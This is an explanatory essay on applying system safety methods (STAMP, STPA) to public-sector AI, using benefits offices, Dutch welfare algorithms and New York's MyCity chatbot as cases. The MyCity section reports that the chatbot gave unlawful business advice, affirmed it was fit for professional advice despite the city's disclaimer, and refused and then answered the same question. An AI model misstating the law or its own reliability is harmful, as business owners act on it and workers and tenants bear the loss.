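# System safety principles for designing, using, maintaining and governing public AI systems

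## What system safety is and why it is applied to public AI

System safety is a branch of engineering aimed at preventing accidents by controlling the whole system of machines, software, the people who work with them, and the organisations that set the rules. It developed in American military aviation and missile programmes after the Second World War. Researchers have since applied it to hospitals and, more recently, to algorithms used by governments.

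A public AI system is an algorithm or model that a public body uses, together with the staff, procedures, suppliers and rules around it. The algorithm may learn from data or follow hand-written rules. Such a system can do serious harm, such as cutting off a family's income, even when the model does exactly what its makers specified. This is the main reason to apply safety engineering to public AI.

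### From missile silos to STAMP

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and pilots got most of the blame. Many flight engineers disagreed, arguing that a team has to design safety into an aircraft, as it does performance or structural strength. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT whose work underlies most of what follows, tells the story in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The intercontinental missiles of the 1950s settled the argument, because they exploded with no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had exploded in their silos. In one silo, engineers had designed the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that after a test the crew would have to lower the missile with the fuel still aboard, and the drive mechanism failed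 in the last five feet of the descent.

The usual practice until then was "fly-fix-fly", which meant flying until there was a crash, repairing the cause and flying again. This was unacceptable for nuclear weapons, where even the first accident could be catastrophic. The Air Force published a system safety specification in 1962, and NASA took up the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 1969 a military standard, MIL-STD-882, made system safety programmes mandatory for everything the Defense Department bought.

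Most engineers continued to explain accidents as chains of events. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the pressure ruptures it, and fragments injure someone. Breaking any link would prevent the injury, so engineers add stronger parts and more barriers. This works well for machines whose parts act independently and affect each other in known ways, but badly once software and people are involved. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the leg sensors produced a false signal, as engineers knew such sensors would. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the software had instructions to shut down the engines when that signal arrived, and it did so 40 metres above the ground.

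Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, an accident results from inadequate control. An investigator asks why the people, technology and rules that should have kept the system safe did not. A broken part is still one possible answer, so the model includes the chain of failures as a special case. A control can be a valve or a line of code, but also a procedure, a law, an insurance contract or a workplace culture.

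In *Safety-III*, her most recent statement of the approach, Leveson (2026) denies that root causes exist. Plenty of safety teaching is less strict. For example, *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, also treats safety as a property of whole systems, but it teaches readers to trace hazards to root causes and rank them by likelihood and severity.

### The basic terms, in one benefits office

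A hypothetical city benefits office pays monthly income support to 10,000 households. A model bought from a supplier compares each household's file with the tax and address registers and flags files that look wrong. Caseworkers investigate the flagged files and can stop a payment. A team leader sets their targets, a ministry writes the rules, and parliament oversees the ministry.

A *loss* is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For claimants, the obvious loss is wrongful denial, where a household entitled to support does not get it. The ministry would also count payments to people who are not entitled to them, and both might count a leak of personal data.

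A *hazard* is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard in this office is that it is withholding a payment based on unverified information. Often the information is right and no harm follows. In the worst case, the tax register is months out of date and the household is owed the full amount. The office cannot make the tax authority update its register faster, but it can decide whether to act on an unverified entry. This is why engineers work on hazards rather than directly on losses. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers control the release of radioactive material but not the wind. They also warn against listing "operator is distracted" as a hazard, and by extension the same applies to "the model makes an error". Those are possible causes, and an analyst who starts from them will overlook others.

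A hazard can be restated as a *safety constraint*, a rule on the system's behaviour that prevents the hazard. For example, the office must not withhold a payment until someone has verified the information behind the decision. A further constraint can cover cases where the first one fails. If the office has withheld a payment on unverified information, it must detect this and restore the money before the rent is due.

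A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The caseworker is a controller because she stops and releases payments and gets feedback through phone calls, letters and appeals. The flagging software also becomes a controller if the office lets it stop payments by itself. The team leader controls the caseworkers, and the ministry controls the office. Each controller relies on a *process model*, a representation of the process it controls. A person's process model is called a mental model. The *control structure* consists of all the controllers and processes, from software and caseworkers up to parliament, and the actions and feedback that connect them. A line in a diagram of the control structure shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas caution that orders may not be followed and that feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

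### A reliable model can be unsafe, and an unreliable one safe

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. *Safety-III* illustrates the difference with the example of a gun, which is equally reliable whether it is fired in an empty desert or a crowded shopping mall, but is less safe in the mall.

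The same thing can happen in the benefits office, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 households have an error in their claim. The model flags 180 of them, but also flags 196 of the 9,800 households whose claims are in order. It is right about 97.8 per cent of all files, which would look good in a tender. But if the office's software is programmed to stop a payment as soon as a flag appears, 196 households lose their income for no reason, even though nothing has broken and the software has followed its instructions. That is more households than the 180 whose errors the model found.

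Leveson's 2003 paper describes an industrial accident of this type. At a chemical reactor in England, the programmers were told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a low-oil warning just after it had added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As specified, it kept the water at a trickle, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

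The office could instead use a far worse model, one that wrongly flags 1,960 of the 9,800 sound claims, but have each flag prompt only a phone call. Payments would continue, and a caseworker could stop them only after seeing proof. This model would raise ten times as many false alarms, yet no household would lose a payment because of it. The arrangement depends on having enough staff to make about two thousand calls. If the backlog grows and caseworkers begin to sign off flags unread, the hazard of wrongly stopped payments returns.

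Improving the model can even make the system less safe. The Carnegie Mellon chapter borrows an example from Leveson in which thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve on a thinner tank may protect people better. In the office, an appeal that restores payment at once serves the same purpose as the valve. A more accurate model might have the same effect as thicker walls if its errors are so rare that the office leaves the appeals desk unstaffed.

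Buyers and developers of AI tend to judge it by the model's scores. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is named after one such score, the area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates one group of cases from another. Kroll and colleagues accept that good scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness are necessary, but argue that these are properties of a component and cannot establish that the system is safe. One of their examples is a model for directing care to high-risk patients. Its developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underrated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

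Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and want regulators to examine the deployed system and its setting. They also call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem, a much stronger claim for which their two-page position paper offers no experiment. A benefits office doesn't need to settle that question, because as long as its model sometimes errs, something outside the model has to catch the errors.

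### Four conditions for control

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes four conditions from Leveson's work. A controller, such as a caseworker, must have a goal, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of it.

The goal includes the safety constraints as well as the objectives. If the caseworker's only target is the number of fraud cases she closes each month, nobody has made her responsible for avoiding wrongful stops. She must also be able to act, and she cannot correct a mistake if only the finance department can release a payment. To observe the process, she needs to know what happens after a decision. If appeals go to a legal team and she never learns the outcomes, she cannot tell wrongful stops from justified ones. Her model of the process has to cover what a month without money does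 to a household. Dobbe adds that a human controller also needs a model of the software. She should know that a flag means two registers disagree and does not prove that someone lied.

If any one of these four conditions is not met, the other three are not enough. A caseworker with the right goal, a way to restore payments and a sound understanding of the software still cannot restore a payment if she does not know it has stopped. Dobbe analysed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal from outside, after the harm had occurred, and found failings under all four conditions.

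### Seven lessons for AI

Dobbe's chapter takes seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and pairs each with a practice for people who build, run or govern AI systems.

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Analysts should look for hazards in the system as a whole, which for a predictive policing tool includes the police practices that produced its data.
2. Accidents are processes that involve the entire system of people, technology and institutions, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately. The practice is to set constraints on all three and to settle who enforces each one.
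3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk, because training a model makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out. Designers should write the safety conditions and assumptions into an explicit process model, using the four conditions above.
4. Operator error is a product of the environment in which the operator works. Designers, operators and the people affected need to compare and update their mental models, and the design should offer more than one way to intervene, let operators act in small steps, and make mistakes visible while they are still reversible.
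5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, since the serious accidents come mostly from flawed requirements and seldom from coding errors. A hazard analysis should therefore take in the software together with the suppliers and cloud platforms it depends on.
6. Systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, in ways that managers can foresee. Audits, investigations of incidents and reporting systems supply the feedback to catch this.
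7. Blame is the enemy of safety. Dobbe's remedy is a "just culture", in which staff can report problems without fear and know beforehand who will judge a risky act, how, and with what right of appeal.

These lessons come from decades of accidents in aviation, chemistry and spaceflight. Dobbe argues that they also apply to AI and illustrates this with cases he studied from outside, but none of his AI cases involves a public body that had adopted the practices. He calls it naive to expect a straightforward transfer, because AI systems are so flexible that their constraints are hard to write down. He also points out that any formal model of a system fixes who holds power in it, and asks that vulnerable people take part in drawing it up. He sees the method as useful for deciding that an office should not use AI for a given task.

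### The steps of STPA and the life of a system

STAMP is a way of thinking about accidents and does not tell anyone what to do on Monday morning. The procedure most engineers build on it is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which looks for hazards before an accident. Its sister method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), serves for investigations afterwards. STPA has four steps:

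1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards, the constraints and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning actions that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which are accounts of how an unsafe control action could come about and end in a loss.

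For the third step, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives analysts a fixed set of prompts. For each control action, they ask what happens if the controller does not provide it, provides it when it should not, provides it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. Suppose a caseworker rightly stops a payment in March, the household proves its entitlement in April, and the stop is still in force in June. The stop has then been applied too long. A loss scenario would explain how that could happen. For example, the household's payslips may have gone to a mailbox that nobody had read since a colleague left. Analysts turn such findings into requirements and tests, and return to the earlier steps when a scenario reveals a hazard they had missed.

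An office can do this work at any point in a system's life, from settling its purpose through design, approval, use, monitoring and change to retirement. Leveson's 2003 paper cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept and requirements phases, when removing a hazard costs least. But an analysis at that point rests on assumptions about how people will use the system, and many hazards arise only when the model is used with actual staff, citizens and rules, even if the model itself does not change. After a year of mostly correct flags, caseworkers may stop checking them. Claimants with irregular shifts may report their income late and receive flags that did not appear in any test file. Parliament may redefine household income while the model goes on applying the old definition.

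*Safety-III* recounts a hospital case that followed this course. A nurse did not give a patient a required medication before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm, but this procedure was new to the hospital and did require it. Nobody told her this, the handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show whose task it was, so each person assumed that someone else had done it. Nobody investigated the whole system until after the third such event.

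Public bodies have the same difficulty with software that advises their staff. In a September 2025 technical report for MIT, John Thomas, Eugenia Kim and two colleagues applied STPA to the health information technology of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that support clinicians' decisions. The analysis was the researchers' own, not the department's. They found seven recurring weaknesses, including late or unused feedback, monitoring that only reacted to problems, and clinical rules that had no owner. They concluded that many of the failures came from how the department governed and maintained its technology.

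## Setting the purpose, the boundary and the losses to prevent

In the first step of STPA, before anyone examines the model, the people responsible for a system decide what they are analysing and why, and list the outcomes they refuse to accept, called losses. A mistake here affects the whole analysis, because analysts trace every later finding back to a listed loss and don't look for the causes of losses missing from the list.

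### From purpose to constraint

The analysis starts with a statement of purpose. Leveson and Thomas ask whether the analysis will cover only death and injury or also matters such as privacy and performance. The hypothetical benefits office might write that it wants to know how using the flagging model to check claims could cause entitled households to lose their income, and what it must change before signing the supplier's contract.

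The most useful boundary includes the parts of the system that its designers have some control over. In a public body, it must also include what managers control, since they set the targets, the staffing and the wording of letters. The benefits office's boundary includes its rules for acting on an entry in the tax authority's register, but not the register itself.

To identify the losses, analysts list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each values, and restate each value as a loss to prevent. In a benefits system, for example, claimants value a steady income, so the loss is an entitled household going without income. Analysts also record any losses they decide to exclude.

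When analysts derive hazards from the losses, they leave out states the system needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard in this sense because aircraft have to fly. Likewise, "the office is checking a household's file" does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas suggest labelling each hazard with the losses it can cause, and grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten.

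A constraint formed by inverting a hazard should not prescribe a solution. For example, if aircraft come too close together, the constraint requires someone or something to detect this and prevent a collision, but it does not specify a collision-avoidance device. The table applies these rules to the benefits office.

| Part | Poor formulation | Better formulation | Fault in the poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
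| Purpose | Make sure the model is responsible | Find out, before buying the model, how its use could cost entitled households their income | Names no outcome and no decision |
| Boundary | The flagging model | The model, the caseworkers and their targets, the letters to claimants and the appeals desk | Omits most of what managers can change |
| Loss | The model flags the wrong household | A household entitled to support goes without it (L1) | Describes a cause inside one component |
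| Hazard | The office makes unsafe decisions | The office is withholding a payment after the household has proved its entitlement (L1) | Uses "unsafe", the very word a hazard should explain |
| Constraint | The office must buy a dashboard of stopped payments | The office must not withhold a payment once the household has proved its entitlement | Picks a solution before anyone has compared the options |

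In a large system, analysts can split a hazard into smaller ones by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. Keeping an aircraft from coming too close to objects on the ground means controlling its deceleration, acceleration and steering. Leveson and Thomas derive ten smaller hazards from these three, and constraints as precise as a minimum rate of braking within a set number of seconds after landing. The benefits office would have to control the receipt of proof and the release of money. It could then require that staff register a payslip on the day it arrives and that payment resume within two working days.

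These decisions are not final, because later steps often reveal hazards that the team missed. An STPA procedure from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, therefore requires teams to document the system, its boundary and its environment, and to keep the scope under change control so that changes to it are recorded.

### Dutch social security, analysed from outside

The procedure is harder to follow when the system consists of several organisations that want different things. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) applied it to Dutch social security while the Netherlands was building up a national supervisor for algorithms. The study covered the two national agencies that pay benefits, the Unemployment Insurance Agency (UWV) and the Social Insurance Bank (SVB). Both use algorithms to award benefits and enforce the rules,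 and both exchange data with other public bodies through a network called SUWInet. Wybe Segeren did the research as an intern at the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which houses the new supervisor. The researchers carried out the analysis themselves, without the two agencies doing any of it.

The data came from academic literature, government documents, the agencies' reports and plans, and interviews. *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists eight interviewees, from the national ombudsman, Amnesty International, the Court of Audit, a government IT consultancy, the human rights institute, the National Client Council, the interior ministry and UWV. The UWV interviewee worked in its enforcement division, and nobody from SVB was interviewed. An employee of the client council represented claimants.

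Before starting on STPA, the researchers carried out an actor analysis, a method from policy studies for working out who is involved in a problem, what they want and what power they have. They did this because social welfare lacks the broad agreement about what counts as safe that exists in fields such as aviation, where system safety developed. They also needed a way to decide which of the many organisations involved in the system to include.

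An actor analysis first maps the organisations and the formal relations between them, then examines each one's interests, views and resources. Segeren placed the actors on a grid of power against interest. Parliament, the ministries and the EU had great power, but algorithms in social security were a small part of their concerns. UWV and SVB had both high power and high interest. The new supervisor was more interested in algorithms than any other oversight body but had no formal powers at the time. Segeren worked largely from public sources and warns that he may have underrated the commitment of some actors, including the social affairs ministry.

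The most useful finding concerned conflicts inside the organisations, which Segeren and colleagues call double binds, a term from earlier research on AI in government. The agencies have to govern with algorithms and also govern the algorithms. They must treat people with care while standardising and automating, and find solutions that fit the individual while treating everyone equally. They must also serve the same citizens they police for fraud. The balance shifts with politics. In the early 2010s the emphasis was on efficiency and fraud, which helped cause the childcare benefits scandal. After the scandal it shifted towards care and service. More recently efficiency has come back, now tied to AI and staff shortages.

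The researchers derived six losses and three hazards from the interviews and the actor analysis. The hazards are that algorithmic systems use flawed logic, that they use flawed information, and that citizens have a flawed understanding of the role of algorithms. Flawed logic could be a poor rule for classifying how much work a disabled person can do, and flawed information could be an income figure that the sending and receiving agencies define differently.

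| Loss | Hazards that can lead to it |
|---|---|
| 1. A citizen uses benefits without being entitled to them, on purpose or by accident | Flawed information; flawed understanding |
| 2. A citizen does not use benefits they are entitled to | Flawed understanding |
| 3. The agency assesses a benefit wrongly | Flawed logic; flawed information |
| 4. A citizen undergoes unjust or disproportionate investigations or measures | Flawed logic; flawed information |
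| 5. A citizen does not get efficient help | Flawed logic |
| 6. A citizen cannot exercise their rights | Flawed understanding |

### Why the constraints stayed general

Segeren and colleagues left specific constraints out of scope, adding that these proved difficult to provide because of the type of system and the breadth of the analysis. The thesis lists some general constraints, which Segeren took from European and Dutch policy documents. These require agencies to prevent arbitrariness and discrimination, limit bias, maintain the quality of data and give citizens information they can understand, but a caseworker or tester could not tell from them whether a particular decision was allowed.

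The wording of the hazards is probably part of the reason. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system, but "flawed logic is used in algorithmic systems" is closer to a cause. The word "flawed" also has the same weakness as "unsafe", because inverting the hazard gives only the rule that the logic must not be flawed. But a more specific hazard would have been hard to write, since it had to apply to everything in the analysis, including fraud risk scans, disability assessments, pensions and child benefit.

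The losses to prevent are easier to define for a single tool. To set a disability percentage, a trained UWV employee compares what a person can still do with a list of job descriptions held in a system. An analyst who studied only that system could write that UWV must not lower anyone's benefit based on a job that no employer offers any more. UWV could check last month's decisions against that rule.

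A public body can therefore work at two scales. A broad actor analysis shows who exchanges data with whom, where duties conflict, and which organisations are able and willing to carry out a remedy. STPA then works best on one decision in one process, such as stopping a payment. The broad analysis is still needed, because a narrow one can miss hazards from elsewhere, such as another agency changing its definition of income. Narrowing the scope also involves judgement. Segeren and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of what to include risked making the analysis subjective, and they used the interviews to keep it close to what the actors thought important.

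### Who decides what counts as a loss

Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to draw up the list of losses. This seldom causes disagreement about an airliner, because passengers, pilots and the airline all want to avoid a crash. At a benefits agency, however, stricter checks may reduce the number of people who draw benefits they are not entitled to (loss 1 in the Dutch list), but they also subject more people to unjust investigations (loss 4). STPA allows analysts to rank losses, but it does not determine how many unjust investigations are acceptable for each fraud prevented. That is a political decision, and someone who answers to voters, such as a minister or a city council, should make it.

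The choice of whose losses to count matters just as much. Segeren listed only losses to citizens and stated that he had left out financial and reputational damage to organisations. A finance ministry might well have started with financial losses. The people with the most to lose also tend to have the least say, and interest groups in the Dutch case had to rely on informal influence. This is the practical reason Dobbe demands that vulnerable people help draw up the model of a system.

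Segeren found many conflicting values but concedes that he did not explicitly use them in the STPA that followed. As a result, the six losses look like a list everyone agreed on. Segeren and colleagues suggest that later research include different conceptions of safety in the analysis itself.

Until someone works out how, an office can at least record the disagreement. For each loss, the record would state who proposed it, who objected and why, who decided, and when the office will review the decision. Suppose the claimants' council in the hypothetical city wants to count any investigation longer than eight weeks as a loss. The fraud team objects that some cases need more time. The alderman settles on twelve weeks, with a review after a year, and the office keeps both sides' objections on file. When people complain about investigations that took ten weeks, the office will know that it accepted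 such delays deliberately and who warned against them.

### A purpose too open to specify

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer questions about owning and running a business. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup reported in *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) that the chatbot told users that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Taking tips and refusing cash are illegal in New York, and so is turning away tenants with vouchers, except in rare circumstances.

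The city kept the chatbot online, labelled it a beta product and told visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. In the terms of STPA's first step, the disclaimer put the job of checking answers outside the system boundary and left it to the business owner. The disclaimer didn't protect the waiter or the tenant who would bear the loss, since they would probably never see it.

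The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions that the chatbot would take, as The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But in March 2025 the city also widened the chatbot's purpose from business to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), which reviews the city's management of the MyCity project, describes the results. The technology office's own tests found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. The chatbot also refused to answer the auditors' question about business trash disposal, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated it. The technology office claimed accuracy above 95 per cent, but the auditors put it between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025, based on the number of questions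 that people had asked. Neither figure separates wrong answers about opening hours from wrong answers that lead a landlord to break the law.

One hazard for this system is that the city tells someone an unlawful act is lawful. The corresponding constraint is that the city must not do so. Both are easy to write, but testing is difficult because the tester has to know which acts are unlawful, and a chatbot meant to answer any question about running a business has to deal with employment, housing, consumer and tax law, and even the rules for funeral homes.

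To estimate the size of the list, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, asked a language model to name the legal and governance frameworks that apply to such a chatbot. One pass produced 21 frameworks and missed five of the areas in which journalists had documented errors. Repeated passes produced 141. In a sample of 30 frameworks, the model found about 15 provisions each, which suggests very roughly 2,100 provisions across all 141. The researchers checked completeness only against errors that were already public.

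Pitis and colleagues believe that software can check an answer against a list this long. Their verifier, a small language model, tests 1,000 criteria in under two seconds. But on recordings of real insurance calls, it passed 19 per cent of the violations as compliant. They do not consider the verifier accurate enough to enforce rules by itself. Someone also has to turn each law into questions the verifier can answer, and keep those questions current. People disagree about whether anyone can make a general-purpose model obey such a list.

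A narrower purpose would have meant far less work. If the chatbot had only helped restaurant owners find the forms for outdoor seating, a licensing officer could have read every permitted answer in an afternoon.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website.

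### Deciding not to automate

The closure, which Mamdani presented as a saving, came more than two years after the launch. An office that works through the first step before buying anything can reach the same decision earlier. It has reason not to go ahead if nobody can write a constraint specific enough to test, or if it cannot enforce the constraint, for instance because it has too few caseworkers to verify the flags before payments stop.

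A court may ask these questions if the office does not. The Dutch government built a system called SyRI to find people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud. Dobbe recounts that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled SyRI and the law behind it unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law gave no information about which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. Without those facts, an analyst could not have written a constraint on when the system may flag a person.

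According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), a spokesperson for New York's current administration said that the city would deploy AI only where it "demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers", and not at the expense of workers, the environment or civil rights. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system, but it does not specify which losses would rule a system out. City Hall did not respond when asked whether it had judged any AI use other than the chatbot inappropriate. Many other uses continue, including a tool in the city's service app that matches a resident's photo to the right type of request. The tool's purpose is much narrower than the chatbot's, and a city employee could list the ways a match can go wrong.

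Declining to automate also leads to losses. Caseworkers make mistakes, and a slow office can leave a family without money just as a bad model can. The Dutch agencies rely on algorithms because they could not otherwise carry out their policies efficiently. A fair comparison therefore assesses the manual process, the proposed system and any narrower version against the same list of losses.

The answer can also be partial or temporary. The hypothetical benefits office might find that the tax register always lags a month behind for people with irregular shifts. It could then have caseworkers check those people's files by hand instead of using the model, and record that it will reconsider once the tax authority supplies up-to-date figures.

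## Mapping who controls the system and what they can see

The hypothetical benefits office has decided that it must not withhold a payment once a household has proved its entitlement, but this constraint has no effect unless someone enforces it. In the second step of STPA, analysts draw the control structure to find out who can enforce the constraint and who would notice if the office broke it.

### Drawing the structure

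The analyst starts the drawing at the bottom of the page with the process to be controlled, here the payments to households. The next level up shows whoever acts on the payments directly, then whoever directs those people, and so on up to parliament, so height represents authority. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as stopping a payment, and arrows pointing up are feedback, such as a call from a household whose money has not arrived. Sideways arrows show other information, such as income data from the tax authority.

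Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few large boxes and splitting them later. They draw two or three pilots as one "flight crew", and the office can draw all its caseworkers as one box until a finding depends on a difference between them. Labels need to be more precise than boxes, so "stop payment" is useful but "command" is not. "Proof of income" is better than "email" because the analysis concerns what people know, not how the message travelled.

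It is sometimes unclear who controls whom. Air traffic control has to respond when pilots declare an emergency, but the pilots have no authority over it. A controller makes decisions to reach a goal and supervises the level below it, so a household that appeals does not control the office, although it can force the office to reply. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that a mistake here rarely changes the results, because later steps look for missing or late feedback as well as missing or late actions.

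A full drawing covers the system's development as well as its operation. *Engineering a Safer World* shows a structure for each, with channels between them. An aircraft manufacturer tells airlines what operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and the airlines report how the aircraft performs over its lifetime. Similarly, the supplier of the flagging model would tell the office what kinds of household it tested the model on, and the office would report cases in which a flag was wrong. A first version of the office's structure, written as a table, might look like this.

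| Controller | What it controls | Actions sent down | Feedback sent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Ministry | Laws, budget | Annual report |
| Ministry | Benefits office | Entitlement rules, funding | Yearly totals for payments and fraud |
| Team leader | Caseworkers | Monthly targets | Number of cases closed |
| Caseworkers | Payments to households | Stop or resume a payment | Payslips, phone calls, letters |
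| Contract manager | Supplier | Contract terms, change requests | Release notes |
| Supplier | Flagging model | New versions | Its own test results |

The model's flags are not in the table because they reach the caseworkers only as information.

### Checking each controller

The analyst checks each row against the four conditions for control: goal, action, observation and model. Leveson and Thomas find the necessary feedback by working backwards from a responsibility. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skidding, which requires the wheel speeds. Suppose the team leader is responsible for ensuring that no payment stays stopped after proof arrives. She must know which households have sent proof and are still waiting, so she needs a list of them. According to the table, she receives the number of cases closed, but she can't identify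 those households from it.

The supplier can correct the model, but the table shows no way for it to learn the outcomes of appeals, so it would go on judging the model by its own tests. The ministry can change the rules and receives figures every year. But a wrongly stopped payment looks like a saving in those figures, so the ministry may misjudge how well the rules work.

Feedback can also arrive promptly but measure the wrong thing. *Engineering a Safer World* describes control rooms, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a display showed that a valve had moved as ordered when it had not. The wiring detected only that the valve had received power. Similarly, a "case closed" status records that a caseworker has finished with a file, but the household may still be without money.

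Delay is also a problem. A ministry that learns of a fault from an annual report may need another year to change the rule. A common remedy is to give more responsibility to a lower level that gets its information sooner. For example, the office could let caseworkers restore a payment without waiting for the ministry or the finance department. But if caseworkers and finance staff can both restore it, each may assume the other has done so. Leveson and Thomas point out that controllers working in parallel can act fast but may lose track of who is responsible.

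### Mapping a Dutch welfare tool with outsiders

No one person in a public body knows the whole structure, and some of it lies outside the organisation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) therefore had municipal staff and outsiders map a real system, Avola. Caseworkers in a Dutch municipality consult Avola when deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits. It is a rule engine, software that applies coded versions of legal rules to a person's data, and it does not learn from past cases. The contractor Bizzomate built it, legal experts validate the coded rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

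The municipality cooperated and shared internal documents, but the researchers ran the analysis. They worked in five stages:

1. They interviewed municipal staff about Avola and about the municipality's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses.
2. They drew a preliminary map.
3. They held a workshop with outsiders on what the register should offer.
4. They held two mapping workshops, one for municipal staff and one for outsiders.
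5. They used the annotated maps to carry out the STPA themselves.

Eight people took part. Four worked for the municipality. Three of them worked in algorithm governance, which includes keeping the register and assessing risks, and the fourth was the product owner, who commissions and manages work on Avola. Two were researchers for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the municipality and reports to the city council. The other two were a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a policy adviser at the Open State Foundation, both civil society organisations. The product owner and one of the governance staff only gave interviews, so six people drew on the maps.

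The preliminary map came mainly from the register. The entry on Avola listed the datasets, the articles of law behind the rules, the caseworker's discretion, the complaints procedure and the route for freedom of information requests. It also stated that the municipality had carried out data protection and fundamental rights assessments. The researchers added some parts they knew from other public documents, to prompt people to consider what else the register had left out.

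Each mapping workshop lasted three hours. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, participants spent 40 minutes alone with a large printed copy of the map and a worksheet, then another 40 minutes comparing notes and adding to the map. The worksheet contained questions about where they would place themselves on the map, what was missing, and what they had to assume. An office could reuse these questions without teaching participants the rest of the method.

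The municipal staff described the top levels of the structure. They explained that the aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and that the aldermen rely on risk assessments when approving or rejecting a system. The aldermen report to the city council, and the staff placed the interior ministry and both houses of parliament above the council. The register showed little of this, although these relationships determine who could order Avola to stop.

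The civil society advisers focused on complaints, technology and the assessments. They added the data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the channels under the EU's AI Act as routes for complaints besides the municipal procedure. They doubted that many residents would use a freedom of information request, which they thought more suited to journalists, academics and people like themselves. They also asked which body held Bizzomate to account, who had taken part in the assessments and when, and whether the results still applied to the version of Avola in use.

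The ombudsman's researchers added the least to the map, mainly youth support organisations and counsellors a resident could turn to. They mostly used it to ask questions, such as which department handles a freedom of information request and whether it is clear to residents which data the municipality uses. One researcher also suggested that a check against the population register or the SUWInet network could go wrong because the data were out of date.

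### Where the feedback stops

De Troya and colleagues used the combined map to develop four hypothetical loss scenarios. They did not report that any resident had wrongly lost benefits through Avola.

The scenarios begin with the ombudsman researcher's point about old data. Avola applies the law correctly to an outdated record and advises that an eligible resident does not qualify. The caseworker shows automation bias, trusting the advice because the software seems only to apply the law, and the resident gets nothing.

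When the resident complains, the municipality sends the complaint to the department concerned, which gives it to the caseworker responsible. That caseworker may well correct the error for this resident. But the fundamental rights assessment recorded that nobody tracked error metrics for Avola, and the researchers infer that the municipality may handle complaints one at a time without looking for patterns. If so, nobody would notice if twenty complaints concerned the same rule or ask for a change, and Bizzomate would leave the rule as it was. Avola does send Bizzomate incident reports, but one of the civil society advisers could not tell whether these were technical logs or accounts of residents' cases. The difference matters because a log of software faults would be empty if the software had worked as specified.

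Suppose the complaint fails and the resident goes to the ombudsman, who wants to know how the law was translated into code. The municipality can hand over the assessment, but it only mentions "legal tests" before deployment without describing them, so the ombudsman may be unable to give the resident a proper answer. The ombudsman could ask for more, because a municipality has to cooperate with an ombudsman's investigation, but this helps only if someone kept a record of the tests.

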